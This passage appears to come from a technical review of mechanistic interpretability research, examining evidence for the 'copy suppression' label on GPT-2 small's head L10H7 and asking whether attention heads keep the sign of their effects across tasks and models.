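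Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 small weak, because patching the MLP direction flipped at most 4.2% of the answers. They interpret such a low rate as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had defended the logit difference as a better measure, because several components usually share a signal, and one component may shift the odds a lot without changing the answer.

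For labeling heads, comparing a direction with its whole component is more useful than settling what to call the direction. Swapping everything in the MLP didn't move the answer towards the wrong name, so the MLP as a whole wasn't supplying the position signal. Makelov and colleagues note that the MLP could instead contain two opposing signals that normally cancel, but they think it unlikely that this would happen in one MLP after another. Similarly, if patching one direction in an attention head's output has a much larger effect than patching the whole output, the result for that direction alone is poor evidence for what the head normally does.

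## All kinds of evidence on one head: copy suppression in GPT-2 small

Most of the evidence about L10H7 in the earlier sections comes from a single kind of sentence. In these sentences, the head attends to "Mary" and lowers the logit of "Mary", and does so less when researchers remove the name movers. McDougall and colleagues studied what the same head does on ordinary text, combining evidence from weights, attribution and ablation. Their study, released in 2023 and revised in 2024, still offers unusually complete evidence for a mechanism label on a single head.

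### Three steps

The label is "copy suppression", and it makes a claim about both what triggers the head and what the head then does:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they favour a second "love".
2. L10H7 attends from "and" back to the earlier "love".
3. L10H7 writes against the unembedding vector of "love", which lowers its logit and leaves more probability for "war".

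The second step is unusual because L10H7 is supposed to attend to earlier copies of the token that the model is about to predict, rather than earlier copies of the current token (here "and"), as a duplicate-token head does. An attention heatmap for one sentence can't show this dependence on the prediction, because the prediction isn't visible in the text.

McDougall and colleagues present copy suppression as the head's main role, but they don't claim to predict how strongly the head will suppress a token in a given context.

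### Behaviour on ordinary text

The tests used OpenWebText, an open imitation of the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. McDougall and colleagues first checked which of the head's effects needed explaining. Mean-ablating L10H7's direct path to the logits raised the model's average loss, about 3.03, by 0.0102. Ablating only its paths through later components raised the loss by 0.0016. Direct logit attribution therefore captures most of this head's effect on the prediction.

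They then sampled from the 5% of positions where the head reduced the loss most. These positions account for half of the head's total benefit. In 80% of the sampled cases, all three steps occurred, according to these conditions:

- **Prediction.** A token already in the text was among the ten most likely next tokens just before L10H7. To find these, the researchers applied the unembedding to the residual stream at that point, a technique called the logit lens.
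- **Attention.** That token was one of the two that L10H7 attended to most.
- **Suppression.** That token was also one of the ten whose logits L10H7 lowered most.

One example text contains the phrase "successfully stopped cocaine and", after which the earlier layers favour "cocaine" again. L10H7 weakens that prediction, and the actual next word is "alcohol".

The 80% figure covers only positions where the head helps, so it is weak evidence about sentences like the one about Mary and John, where the head lowers the right answer's score. It also has no baseline for how often another head would meet the same conditions. The head's weights provide a more general test.

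### What the head writes

If L10H7 suppresses whatever it attends to, each token should strongly lower its own logit through the head's full OV matrix. McDougall and colleagues computed this matrix with the first MLP's output in place of the plain embedding. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the token was among the ten whose logits the head lowers most when attending to it. A random ranking of about 50,000 tokens would put it there once in 5,000 cases. The earlier copy-score test showed something similar for names, and this result extends it to most of the vocabulary.

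The head mostly does not suppress function words such as "of", "the" and "their". Suppressing them is less useful, because one occurrence of "of" does little to raise the probability a model assigns to the word appearing again soon.

The weights also predict what happens on real text. The test used pairs of positions in OpenWebText where L10H7 put more than 10% of its attention on the earlier one. In 78.24% of these pairs, the earlier token was among the ten that the head's direct effect lowered most.

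However, the token the head reads isn't always the one it lowers most. In 42% of pairs, the token it read was among the ten it lowered most, but another token came first. In 90% of those cases, the other token was closely related to the one it read, according to a fixed set of rules. For example, when the head read "prisons", it lowered "prison" most, and when it read "keley", a fragment of "Berkeley", it lowered the whole name most. McDougall and colleagues suggest that "semantic copy suppression" may be a better description.

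Evidence from a sparse autoencoder also links L10H7 to token suppression. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a model's activations using many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained one on the attention output of GPT-2 small's layer 10 and found features that suppress tokens. Judging by the autoencoder's weights, L10H7 contributes most to these features. This supports the claims about the sign and content of the head's output, but not the claim about what triggers that output.

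### What the head attends to

To test the trigger, McDougall and colleagues used the head's query and key weights. They supposed that the residual stream at the current position held only a prediction of token $p$, in the form of its unembedding vector $u_p$, and that an earlier position held only token $s$, in the form of the first MLP's output $m_s$. Leaving out biases and a constant factor, the raw attention score is then

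$$\text{score}(p, s) = (W_Q\, u_p) \cdot (W_K\, m_s)$$

If the label is right, then when the model is predicting "love", the head should give "love" a higher attention score than any other token. The predicted token got the highest score for 95.72% of the vocabulary.

A head that simply matched similar words might also produce this result, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and its unembedding. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the calculation with $m_p$ in place of $u_p$, as if $p$ were the current token rather than the predicted one. The typical token then no longer ranked first, and in a version of the test that included biases, its median rank fell from 1 to between 60 and 80.

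L3H0, a duplicate-token head, shows the opposite result. Its median rank is 2 when the query holds the current token, but about 1,900 when it holds a prediction. Both heads attend to earlier copies of a token, but L3H0 matches the current token, while the copy-suppression head matches the predicted one.

### Keeping only the claimed mechanism

These tests show that L10H7 can do copy suppression, but not how much of its behaviour on real text is copy suppression. To find out, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except the claimed mechanism and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They call this copy suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA). An ordinary ablation can't answer the question because it removes the head's whole effect, including copy suppression.

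CSPA places two restrictions on what L10H7 contributes from the positions it reads:

- **The QK restriction** limits which positions count. It keeps the contributions from the 5% of tokens in the text that the model most strongly predicts as the next token, again according to the logit lens. It replaces the other contributions with their averages.
- **The OV restriction** limits what each position can contribute. It keeps only the part of the contribution that lies along the unembedding vector of the token at that position, and only if that part is negative.

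If $r_s$ is the contribution from token $s$, and $\hat{u}_s$ is the token's unembedding vector scaled to length one, the OV restriction replaces $r_s$ with

$$\min(0,\; r_s \cdot \hat{u}_s)\; \hat{u}_s$$

Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, $\hat{u}_{\text{love}} = (0.6, 0.8)$, and reading "love" contributes $(-3, 1)$. The dot product is −1.8 + 0.8 = −1, so CSPA keeps $(-0.6, -0.8)$, which lowers "love" by the same amount as the full contribution. It discards the remaining $(-2.4, 1.8)$, which had no direct effect on "love" but could have affected other tokens. If the dot product had been positive, CSPA would have kept nothing.

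The score compares two distances from the intact model's predictions, both measured with KL divergence and averaged over many positions. $D_{\text{CSPA}}$ is the distance after CSPA, and $D_{\text{MA}}$ is the distance after mean-ablating the whole of the head's direct effect:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{CSPA}}}{D_{\text{MA}}}$$

The score is 100% if CSPA leaves the predictions unchanged, and 0% if it changes them as much as removing the head's direct effect. Here is an invented example with two positions:

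| | $D_{\text{MA}}$ | $D_{\text{CSPA}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Position where the head matters a lot | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Position where it matters little | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The score is 1 − 0.05/0.21, or about 76%. At the second position, CSPA distorts the predictions more than removing the head would, but this barely changes the score because the average depends mostly on positions where the head has a large effect.

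The actual scores for L10H7 were:

| Restriction | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| QK only | 95.2% |
| OV only | 81.1% |
| Both (CSPA) | 76.9% |

Nearly all the effect comes from tokens the model was already inclined to predict. The OV restriction causes the larger loss, so L10H7 also writes something besides the negative of the token it reads. Some of this is probably suppression of related words. In the 1% of positions where removing the head changed the predictions most, CSPA explained 88.1% of the effect.

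### How to read the 76.9%

The appendices give several reasons to be careful about reading this number as "76.9% of what L10H7 does is copy suppression", which is roughly how the paper describes it.

The share of L10H7's effect that CSPA explains depends on the measure. KL divergence counts any change in the predictions, whether it makes them better or worse. Measured by the average change in loss, where help and harm cancel, CSPA explained 82% of the effect. Measured by the average *size* of the change in loss, it explained only 45%. This measure gives more weight to positions where the head changes the score of an unlikely token that turns out to be correct, which affects the loss but barely affects KL divergence. L10H7 was harmful at almost as many positions as it was useful, although it reduced the loss on average.

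McDougall and colleagues also ran the same procedure on every head in layers 9 to 11. L10H7 scored highest, but many others scored above 50%, so the natural baseline is not zero. Part of this comparison used a looser version of CSPA that also kept positive components, and an ordinary copying head might well pass that version. Even so, L10H7's score of 76.9% is less distinctive than it sounds.

The QK restriction is also fairly lenient. It deletes contributions from tokens that the model doesn't predict, but keeps the head's actual attention weights for the remaining tokens, however the head arrived at them. In a stricter test, the researchers recalculated the attention to each token using only the part of the residual stream along that token's unembedding vector. With the OV circuit unchanged, this preserved just 25% of the head's effect. Allowing for related words, and fitting a scale and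 an offset for each token in the vocabulary, raised this to 61%.

The head's attention depends on more than the predicted token's unembedding vector. In the sentences about Mary and John, L10H7's greater attention to "Mary" than to "John" depends slightly more on the part of the name movers' output perpendicular to that vector than on the part along it. McDougall and colleagues don't know what the perpendicular part represents, but they think it unlikely to reflect a separate function, because the two parts tend to matter on the same prompts. The 61% version's failures also suggest this. It went badly wrong at 57 of 6,000 positions, and in 39 of those the intact head attended most to a capitalised word, so it seems to have been suppressing a name in a way the 61% version didn't capture.

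The evidence is therefore strong that L10H7 mostly suppresses tokens the model is about to repeat, so "copy suppression" is a well-supported description of the head's inputs and outputs. The evidence is weaker on how the head detects these tokens, so its computation is only partly explained.

### One mechanism behind two older labels

Before this study, L10H7 had two labels from two artificial datasets, and copy suppression predicts the behavior behind both. The head was called a negative name mover on the sentences about Mary and John and an anti-induction head on repeated random tokens.

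In the sentences about Mary and John, the prediction that triggers L10H7 should come from the name movers. To test this, McDougall and colleagues replaced only the input that the two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, receive from the name movers, using the name movers' output on sentences with three unrelated names. Both heads then attended almost equally to "Mary" and the first "John", with a difference of 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10, so their usual extra attention to the name that occurs once depends on the name movers' output.

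On repeated random tokens, induction heads predict the token that followed the current one last time. L10H7 attends to that token's earlier appearance and lowers its logit, making it an anti-induction head. The researchers scored heads from several families of models on copy suppression and anti-induction, by how much each head lowered the correct token's logit. Among heads with positive scores on both, the scores were strongly correlated, and L10H7 ranked highest on both. The correlation leaves out heads that suppressed on only one task, so it doesn't show that the two labels always apply to the same heads. On natural text, the researchers found heads that did copy suppression without anti-induction, and the reverse.

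In both datasets the copied token is correct, so the head looks as if its function is to suppress correct answers. On ordinary text, repeating an earlier word is often a wrong prediction, and suppressing it lowers the loss on average. Someone who had studied only the examples with names might reasonably have looked for a mechanism involving grammatical roles.

In the Pythia models, by contrast, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that copy-suppression heads help with these sentences, because they lower "John" rather than "Mary". They explain that earlier layers in these models already predict both names strongly, and that the heads lower the one that occurs more often. The label "copy suppression" can therefore fit the heads in both Pythia and GPT-2 small, but "negative head", if it means one that harms the task, fits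 only those in GPT-2 small.

### Does the head suppress copies or falsehoods?

Ortu and colleagues had given L10H7 and L11H10 a rival label, factual recall heads, based on how GPT-2 small handles false statements. When a prompt states something false and then repeats the statement without its last word, as in "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is", the model usually gives the false answer. They found that boosting the two heads made the true answer more common.

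Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, reproduced the effect by multiplying the heads' attention to the stated answer by a factor $\alpha$, where $\alpha = 1$ is the normal model. The model gave the true answer to 412 of 10,000 prompts at $\alpha = 1$ and to 5,032 at $\alpha = 5$. Boosting random heads in the same layers mostly left the false answers in place.

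They then changed the statement in each prompt to a true one. A copy-suppression head should suppress true statements too, while a head that suppresses only falsehoods should not. Boosting the heads reduced the share of correct answers to below 90% at $\alpha = 5$ and below 70% at $\alpha = 10$. Boosting three heads in Pythia-6.9B, a much larger model, also reduced it to below 70% at $\alpha = 10$, and the model mostly output "the" or "also" instead.

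The model seems to have often copied the true answer from the subject's name, which contained it in 62% of the GPT-2 prompts. At $\alpha = 10$, the model gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the others. The heads seem to have removed one candidate for copying, leaving the model to use its remaining candidates, which often included another word to copy.

Campregher and colleagues reasonably conclude that the heads suppress copying in general. The intervention is artificial, since multiplying an attention weight by 10 can raise it far above 1, and some of the damage at high multipliers may come from general disruption. But the drop at $\alpha = 5$ is hard to explain if the heads suppress only falsehoods.

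### How much self-repair it explains

Copy suppression also accounts for part of the self-repair in GPT-2 small. If researchers remove the name movers, the prediction of "Mary" weakens, and L10H7 has less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured each later component's direct contribution to the logit difference before and after the removal, $x_c$ and $y_c$, and defined its share of the repair as

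$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

The negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, together accounted for 39%, and backup heads accounted for much of the rest. When the name movers predict a name, the negative heads attend to it more and lower its logit, while the backup heads, which would raise its logit, attend to it less. Removing the name movers therefore reduces the suppression and increases the copying, and both changes favour "Mary".

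The two negative heads also compensate for each other. If L10H7's output doesn't reach L11H10, the later head receives an unsuppressed prediction and suppresses it. This explains up to half of L10H7's small indirect effect. When the researchers ablated the other indirect paths but left the one to L11H10 intact, the loss rose by 0.0008 instead of 0.0016.

We can check whether 39% is typical using measurements by Gupta and colleagues. In GPT-2 XL, weaker copy suppression supplied 0.32 of the 0.83 logits of repair that came from heads and MLPs, which is also 39%. Their results for the six Pythia models are much less regular. The last column below is the third column divided by the second.

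| Model | Repair by heads and MLPs (logits) | Part from weaker copy suppression | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.74 | 0.58 | 78% |
| 1B | 0.98 | −0.05 | −5% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 2.8B | 0.35 | 0.17 | 48% |
| 6.9B | 0.26 | 0.11 | 41% |
| 12B | 0.22 | 0.08 | 35% |

In the 1B and 1.4B models, the heads chosen as copy suppressors contributed nothing to the repair. This may reflect the choice of heads more than the models themselves, because the study always included the two highest-scoring heads, even if their scores were low.

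### Weaker evidence in other models

McDougall and colleagues list limited transfer to other models as one of the main limits of their work. In GPT-2 Medium, the QK test identified two heads, both among the three most negative on the sentences about names. Pythia models also had copy-suppression heads, but with weaker effects. In Llama-2 7B and 13B, some heads suppressed copies on natural text, but their direct effects were smaller still, and on the name sentences the heads no longer divided clearly into positive and negative. The researchers suggest that larger models spread the behaviour over more heads. None of these models has undergone close to the full set of tests.

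More recent results also show a decline with model size, at least within one family. Gupta and colleagues scored each head by the share of sampled tokens that pass the OV test or the share that pass the QK test, whichever is lower. One head in Pythia-410M and two in Pythia-12B reached 0.5. In the intact 410M model, the copy suppressors lowered the logit difference by about 1.1, a quarter of its final value, compared with 0.2, or about 5%, in the 12B model. This comparison again uses only sentences about names, so it could easily miss a head that mainly suppresses other words.

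### Why would a model learn to suppress copies?

McDougall and colleagues explain what L10H7 does but not why such heads form. They offer three possible reasons.

A model gains little by raising a probability from 99% to 99.9%, but loses a lot if the prediction is wrong. L10H7 makes the model's predictions less concentrated and, by the paper's measure, less overconfident. Most heads have the opposite effect on both.

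The paper adds that removing the head's direct effect is enough to turn the model from overconfident to underconfident. It probably has the direction reversed, since the measurement shows that the head reduces overconfidence, and removing it should therefore make the model more overconfident. The paper also notes that better calibration could be a side effect rather than the reason the head formed.

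Most words become more likely once they have appeared in a text. Early heads may learn to copy them too readily (naive copying), and later heads may learn to correct this.

If a model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, the current token's embedding directly raises that token's own logit, and a copy-suppression head could offset this. This can't fully explain copy suppression, because Pythia models use separate matrices and still have these heads, although the strongest ones found were in models that share the matrix.

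To test the naive-copying account, McDougall and colleagues proposed checking whether suppressors form at the same time as copying heads. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) has since tracked both through the training of three Pythia models. Early in training, all three models favored the repeated name, "John", over the correct one, "Mary", for a time. The 160M model did worst at step 2,000, when it chose the correct name only 32% of the time. Some of its heads were already copying the repeated name, but L8H9, the head that suppresses it most in the finished model, put less than 1% of its attention on the second "John". A thousand steps later, L8H9 put 85% of its attention there and had begun to lower the logit of "John".

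Dahiya and Blondin then copied L8H9's weights from the finished model into the early one, leaving everything else unchanged. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, which is 35% of the way to its final value. The same transplant closed 68% of the gap in the 410M model and 41% in the 1B model. This fits the idea that suppression develops to correct copying, but the order alone doesn't prove it, and they don't explain why copying comes first. They also chose L8H9 for its effect on this task, without running the QK test that would show whether it responds to predictions as L10H7 does.

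Gupta and colleagues found a related pattern in the four smaller Pythia models. The lead of "Mary" over "John" rises above its final value in the middle layers and then falls. This excess and the strength of copy suppression broadly develop together during training. But the excess disappears if one compares "Mary" with the average token instead of "John", so it may not reflect a general tendency to predict "Mary" too strongly.

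*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes small transformers that sort lists, in which one head can switch to copy suppression during training and slightly adjust the output of a dominant copying head. The suppressing head can't read the copying head's output, so its adjustment can't be a correction made in response to that head's prediction. If the term "copy suppression" applies to both this head and L10H7, it covers heads that lower copied tokens without the trigger in step 1.

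## Evidence from other tasks: whether a head keeps its sign

L10H7 suppresses tokens the model is about to repeat, whether or not they are correct. This lowers the right answer's score in the sentences about Mary and John but reduces the average loss on ordinary text. A head's effect on the correct answer can therefore change sign between tasks even if the head behaves the same way in each.

### What changes when the task changes

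A head's direct effect on the logit of an answer $y$ is the sum of $a(t,j)\; u_y \cdot W_O W_V x_j$ over the positions it reads. Only $W_O W_V$ is the same on every prompt. On a new task a different token is correct, so we measure the effect along a different $u_y$. The head may attend to different positions, and the residual stream $x_j$ may hold different information there. Later layers may also use the same output differently.

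Changing which token is correct is enough to reverse the sign of a head's effect on the correct answer. On prompts that state a falsehood, such as the one about the official language of Australia, *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) found that L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 push the model towards the false answer, while L10H7 and L11H10 push it towards the true one. All five attend to the same word, the false answer in the prompt. The first three are the name movers, which help with the sentences about Mary and John but hurt here. The other two are the negative heads, which do the reverse. All five could be doing the same thing to the token they read in both tasks.

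The prompt's wording matters less if the right answer stays the same. Campregher and colleagues replaced the opening word "Redefine" with nine other phrases, including "This is true", and the most influential heads in GPT-2 small still favoured the same answer, though the strength varied somewhat.

Two heads in one model can also follow the same rule with opposite effects on the task. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes two copy-suppression heads in Pythia-160M. On the name sentences, L9H5 suppresses the correct name and L8H9 suppresses the wrong one, so L9H5 counts as "negative" and L8H9 as "positive".

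Sometimes the effect on a given token changes too. The Sudoku head that lowers digits already in a column also raises digits missing from it, and *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* reports the same behaviour in heads specialised in rows and boxes.

### How to identify writers and cancellers

In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang assigned signs to heads on one task and then examined the same heads on other tasks. The study builds on work on function vectors, which are combinations of head outputs that can make a model perform a task. For example, inserting the function vector for antonyms can make a model produce antonyms even when the prompt contains no examples of them.

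The main tasks use number pairs and two possible answers, A and B. A prompt gives four worked examples and a query:

3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,

The intended rule here is "A if the sum is above 7", so the answer is A. In the "hierarchical" task, the rule may instead depend on whether the first number is above 3, whether the second is, or whether the two are equal. In the "modular" task, it depends on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Three Pythia models and two tasks give six settings.

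Han-yu Wang sorted the heads in four steps:

1. On 192 prompts, measure each head's DLA for the right letter minus the wrong one. Subtract its average after shuffling the letters in the examples, so that a fixed preference for A or B drops out. Keep the heads that still stand out, and add those with the largest uncorrected DLA. This leaves 20 to 30 heads.
2. Build pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules. Run the second prompt with one head's direct contribution taken from the first, using path patching, and measure how far the answer moves towards the first prompt's answer.
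3. Call a head a writer if it accounts for at least +5% of the difference between the two prompts on average, and a canceller if it accounts for −5% or less. The effect must also be statistically significant.
4. Fix the two groups, then remove them on 500 new prompts.

Suppose the model favours A by 1 nat on the first prompt (+1) and B by 1 nat on the second (−1), a difference of 2 nats. If substituting one head's contribution from the first prompt moves the second result from −1 to −0.8, the head accounts for +10% of the difference and is a writer, whereas a move to −1.2 would mean it accounts for −10% and is a canceller.

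The six settings produced 54 writer and 27 canceller assignments, and some heads were assigned a role on both tasks. Only 96 to 121 of the 200 pairs in each setting counted, because the others showed too small a difference or one in the wrong direction. The roles therefore describe how heads behave on prompts where the model responded to the rule. Fixing the groups before the last step matters because heads chosen for their effect on some prompts would probably show it again on the same prompts.

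### Two groups that hide each other

The first three result columns below give the change in the log-odds of the correct letter, in nats, when zero ablation removes a group. The last two give accuracy.

| Setting | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, cancellers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% | 61.4% |
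| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% | 60.0% |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% | 65.4% |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% | 59.0% |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% | 58.2% |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% | 59.8% |

Removing the cancellers raised the log-odds of the right letter by 0.13 to 0.29 nats, which multiplies its odds by about 1.14 to 1.34. Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

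In the first row, the eight writers and the six cancellers each have a clear effect on the log-odds, but the two effects almost exactly offset each other. Removing all 14 heads together therefore causes no average change, which could mislead someone into concluding that the heads play no part in the task. Self-repair can also produce a result of zero, but it explains little here because the separate effects already add up to nearly zero.

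Ranking heads by the size of their ablation effect doesn't solve this problem. Han-yu Wang listed the 20 heads with the largest effects in each setting. On the hierarchical task, the lists included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. On the modular task, they included 16 of the 27 writers and 1 of the 13 cancellers. So an unsigned list of "important heads" would contain heads with mostly different roles on the two tasks.

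### Lowering the right letter or raising the wrong one

The paper describes cancellers as suppressing the right letter, but its contrast between the two letters can't distinguish suppressing the right letter from promoting the wrong one. "Mary minus John" has the same ambiguity. An ordinary copying head that attended to the wrong letter in the examples could therefore count as a canceller.

Measuring the two answers separately would help. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) does this for L31H13 in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, on prompts where negation makes the model switch answers, for example from "Red" to "Blue". Undoing the change in this head's contribution from the answer tokens raised the original answer's log-probability by 0.129 nats and lowered the alternative's by only 0.028. The head therefore mainly suppresses the original answer. The alternative's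 small fall may just reflect that probabilities sum to one.

The contrast also misses heads that raise both letters equally, and these may transfer best. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) distinguishes heads that help a model recognise the possible answers from heads that help it choose among them. The recognition heads were largely the same across datasets, while the others varied substantially. In three Llama models, removing recognition heads found on one sentiment dataset cut accuracy to near zero on three other datasets.

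### How much do the accuracy gains show?

The intact models in Han-yu Wang's study are right only 54.6% to 60.8% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The two letters also aren't equally common under the stated rules. For example, the two numbers are equal in only 8 of the 64 possible pairs. If number pairs and rules are uniformly random, with no balancing of the letters, always giving the more common letter would score about 61% on the hierarchical task and 71% on the modular one. None of the intact models scores higher than this. An ablation could therefore raise accuracy merely by making the model give the more common letter more often.

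Mean ablation is a better test of this because it preserves a head's average push towards either letter. Replacing the cancellers' outputs with their means still raised the log-odds of the right letter in all six settings, by 0.09 to 0.29 nats, so a fixed preference is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Accuracy changed less consistently, by −0.2 to +7.4 points. On the modular task, replacing the writers' outputs with their means raised accuracy in all three models, by up to 8.8 points, although the average log-odds of the right letter fell. There is good evidence that the two groups push in opposite directions, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence that cancellers make the models worse at the task.

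The examples also don't always determine which letter the model should choose. In the example above, all four worked examples fit both the intended rule and "A if the second number is above 3", another of the task's rules, which gives B for the query. A head that pushed towards B would be counted as pushing against the right answer, even though it followed a rule that fits all the examples. With random numbers, this alternative rule would fit the examples but give a different answer on about 8% of the prompts that use the sum rule.

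### Would the attention patterns have revealed the sign?

At the end of the prompt, writers on average attend more than cancellers to the letters in the examples and less to the commas and spaces. Writers put 34% to 52% of their attention on the letters, depending on the setting, and cancellers put 9 to 17 percentage points less. The commas and spaces receive 15% to 29% of cancellers' attention, compared with 4% to 17% of writers'.

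Someone who already knew the roles of some heads might use this difference to guess the roles of others, but it is a difference between group averages, and attending less to the letters doesn't imply a negative effect. For 20 of the 27 canceller assignments, the examples and query contribute more in total size to the head's DLA than the first token, commas and spaces do, so the opposition mostly doesn't come from the extra attention to punctuation.

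L11H4 in Pythia-410M is the canceller with the most negative average DLA on both tasks. Almost all of its negative contribution comes from the letters in the examples, which are the positions that writer heads attend to most. Han-yu Wang tested whether this contribution depends on what the head reads there by keeping every attention weight fixed and shuffling the value vectors among the positions. With attention weights of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), for example, the 0.6 might now apply to a comma's value vector instead of a letter's.

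On the hierarchical task, shuffling changed the head's DLA from −0.216 to −0.040 nats, removing 82% of the negative contribution. On the modular task, the DLA changed from −0.215 to −0.103 nats, a reduction of 52%. The attention pattern stayed the same, so it can't explain the change. The exact percentages are uncertain. On the modular task, the 95% interval for the change runs from 0.015 to 0.206 nats, or 7% to 96% of the original contribution. Shuffling would also disrupt a head that relied on the first token alone, so only the split by source position connects the effect to the letters.

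### The same heads on antonyms and capitals

Both groups kept their signs in all three models when Han-yu Wang transferred them between the hierarchical and modular tasks in both directions. This is a fairly easy test, because the prompts have the same format and the same two answers. The groups from the two tasks also overlap. In Pythia-410M, all three modular cancellers are among the six hierarchical ones.

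A harder test applied the groups from Pythia-410M to prompts with four examples of antonyms or capital cities. Removing the writers lowered the correct answer's logit on both tasks, whichever rule task the group came from. Removing either group of cancellers raised that logit on capitals, by 0.14 and 0.23. On antonyms, removing the three modular cancellers had no clear effect (+0.03), but removing the six hierarchical cancellers lowered the logit by 1.56. The hierarchical group opposes the right answer on number rules and capitals but appears to support it on antonyms.

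L11H4 on its own also appears to switch. Removing it lowered the logit of the correct antonym by 0.069 (the 95% interval excludes zero) and had almost no effect on capitals. But it can't account for much of the group's reversal, because its effect is only about 4% of the group's. It also belongs to the modular group, which barely affected antonyms. Most of the group's fall of 1.56 must depend on the other three hierarchical cancellers, L10H8, L13H1 and L19H15, either individually or in combination with the rest. The paper doesn't make this comparison, and a natural next step would be to test those three heads separately.

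The size of the reversal is also uncertain because the measure changed with the task. The measure was the log-odds between two letters for the number rules and the logit of one word for antonyms. A fall of 1.56 in that logit doesn't necessarily make the antonym less likely, because the other logits may have fallen too. Han-yu Wang acknowledges that the task and the measure changed together. Using the antonym's log-probability, or its logit relative to a plausible wrong word, would make the two tasks easier to compare.

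### A suppressor that stops attending

A head can also keep its sign but lose most of its effect. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. On name sentences, the negative mover head L19H1 attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit, and it contributes more to the correct choice than any other head. "Negative" refers only to the head's effect on the token it attends to.

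The second task, Colored Objects, lists three items, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. After one worked example, the model always outputs one of the three listed colours, but the right one only 49.6% of the time. L19H1 accounts for about 1% of the logit difference on this task. It puts most of its attention on the first token and typically less than 5% on the colours. It still lowers the logits of the colours it does attend to, so its OV circuit has the same sign.

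To test this, Merullo and colleagues forced L19H1 to split its attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 78.1%, which shows that the head suppresses the colours it attends to, as it does with names. The result doesn't show that the model could do this unaided, because the experimenters used the right answer to decide where the head should attend.

Three inhibition heads, which steer the mover heads away from the repeated name in the name sentences, also had a different effect on Colored Objects. They attended to the colours without singling out the wrong ones, and patching in their outputs from other prompts improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%. Forcing them to attend to the wrong colours raised accuracy to 81.5%, or to 93.7% in combination with L19H1. The mover heads then paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from how the inhibition heads work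 on the name sentences.

### Shared heads and shared mechanisms

Merullo and colleagues found that 25 of the 32 heads most important for either task, or 78%, were important for both. This overlap doesn't establish that the heads play the same role in both. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified important heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models. With one selection method, removing a task's own components lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing those selected for other tasks. With another method, the gap was 5.4 points. The same components could be important for many tasks because almost everything the model does depends on them.

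This caution applies less to attention heads, because much of the overlap between tasks came from MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, only 3 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks were heads. In the GPT-2 Medium study, an unrelated task, choosing a later year, shared only 3 or 4 of its 18 components with the two main tasks, so a large overlap isn't automatic. The study's attention interventions also changed the behaviour of later heads in the predicted direction, which a list of shared heads couldn't have shown.

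### Changing only the context

The sign of an ablation effect can reverse even when the question stays the same. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) gave Gemma-2b false information about capital cities, in either a single sentence or a persuasive paragraph, and then asked for the capital. The table shows how removing each of four heads changed the probability of the false answer in the context.

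| Head removed | After a false sentence | After a false paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| L8H0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| L15H6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| L9H3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| L13H5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Li and colleagues chose these heads for their large effects after a false sentence, which could explain somewhat smaller effects in the other condition, but not why two of them reversed. They call all four "context heads", which is confusing because removing them after a false sentence makes the model rely *more* on the context. By the usual reading of an ablation, all four support the remembered answer after a false sentence, and L9H3 and L13H5 support the context after a false paragraph. Removing a head can also change what later layers do, so the table doesn't show whether the heads' own outputs changed sign.

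The same study found that ablating more heads doesn't always help more, even when ablating each one alone helps. After a false paragraph, the model gave the remembered answer a probability of 0.03. Ablating the best single head raised this to 0.12 and ablating the top three raised it to 0.24, but ablating the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

Another way to test a head's role is to move its output into a prompt that asks for something else. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, did this with L0H0, the leading head in a group of five that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct needs to add and subtract clock times. Moving its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209 nats. But the rise was slightly larger, at 1.338 nats, in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, so the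 output seems to have carried general information about the prompt it came from instead of an instruction to add.

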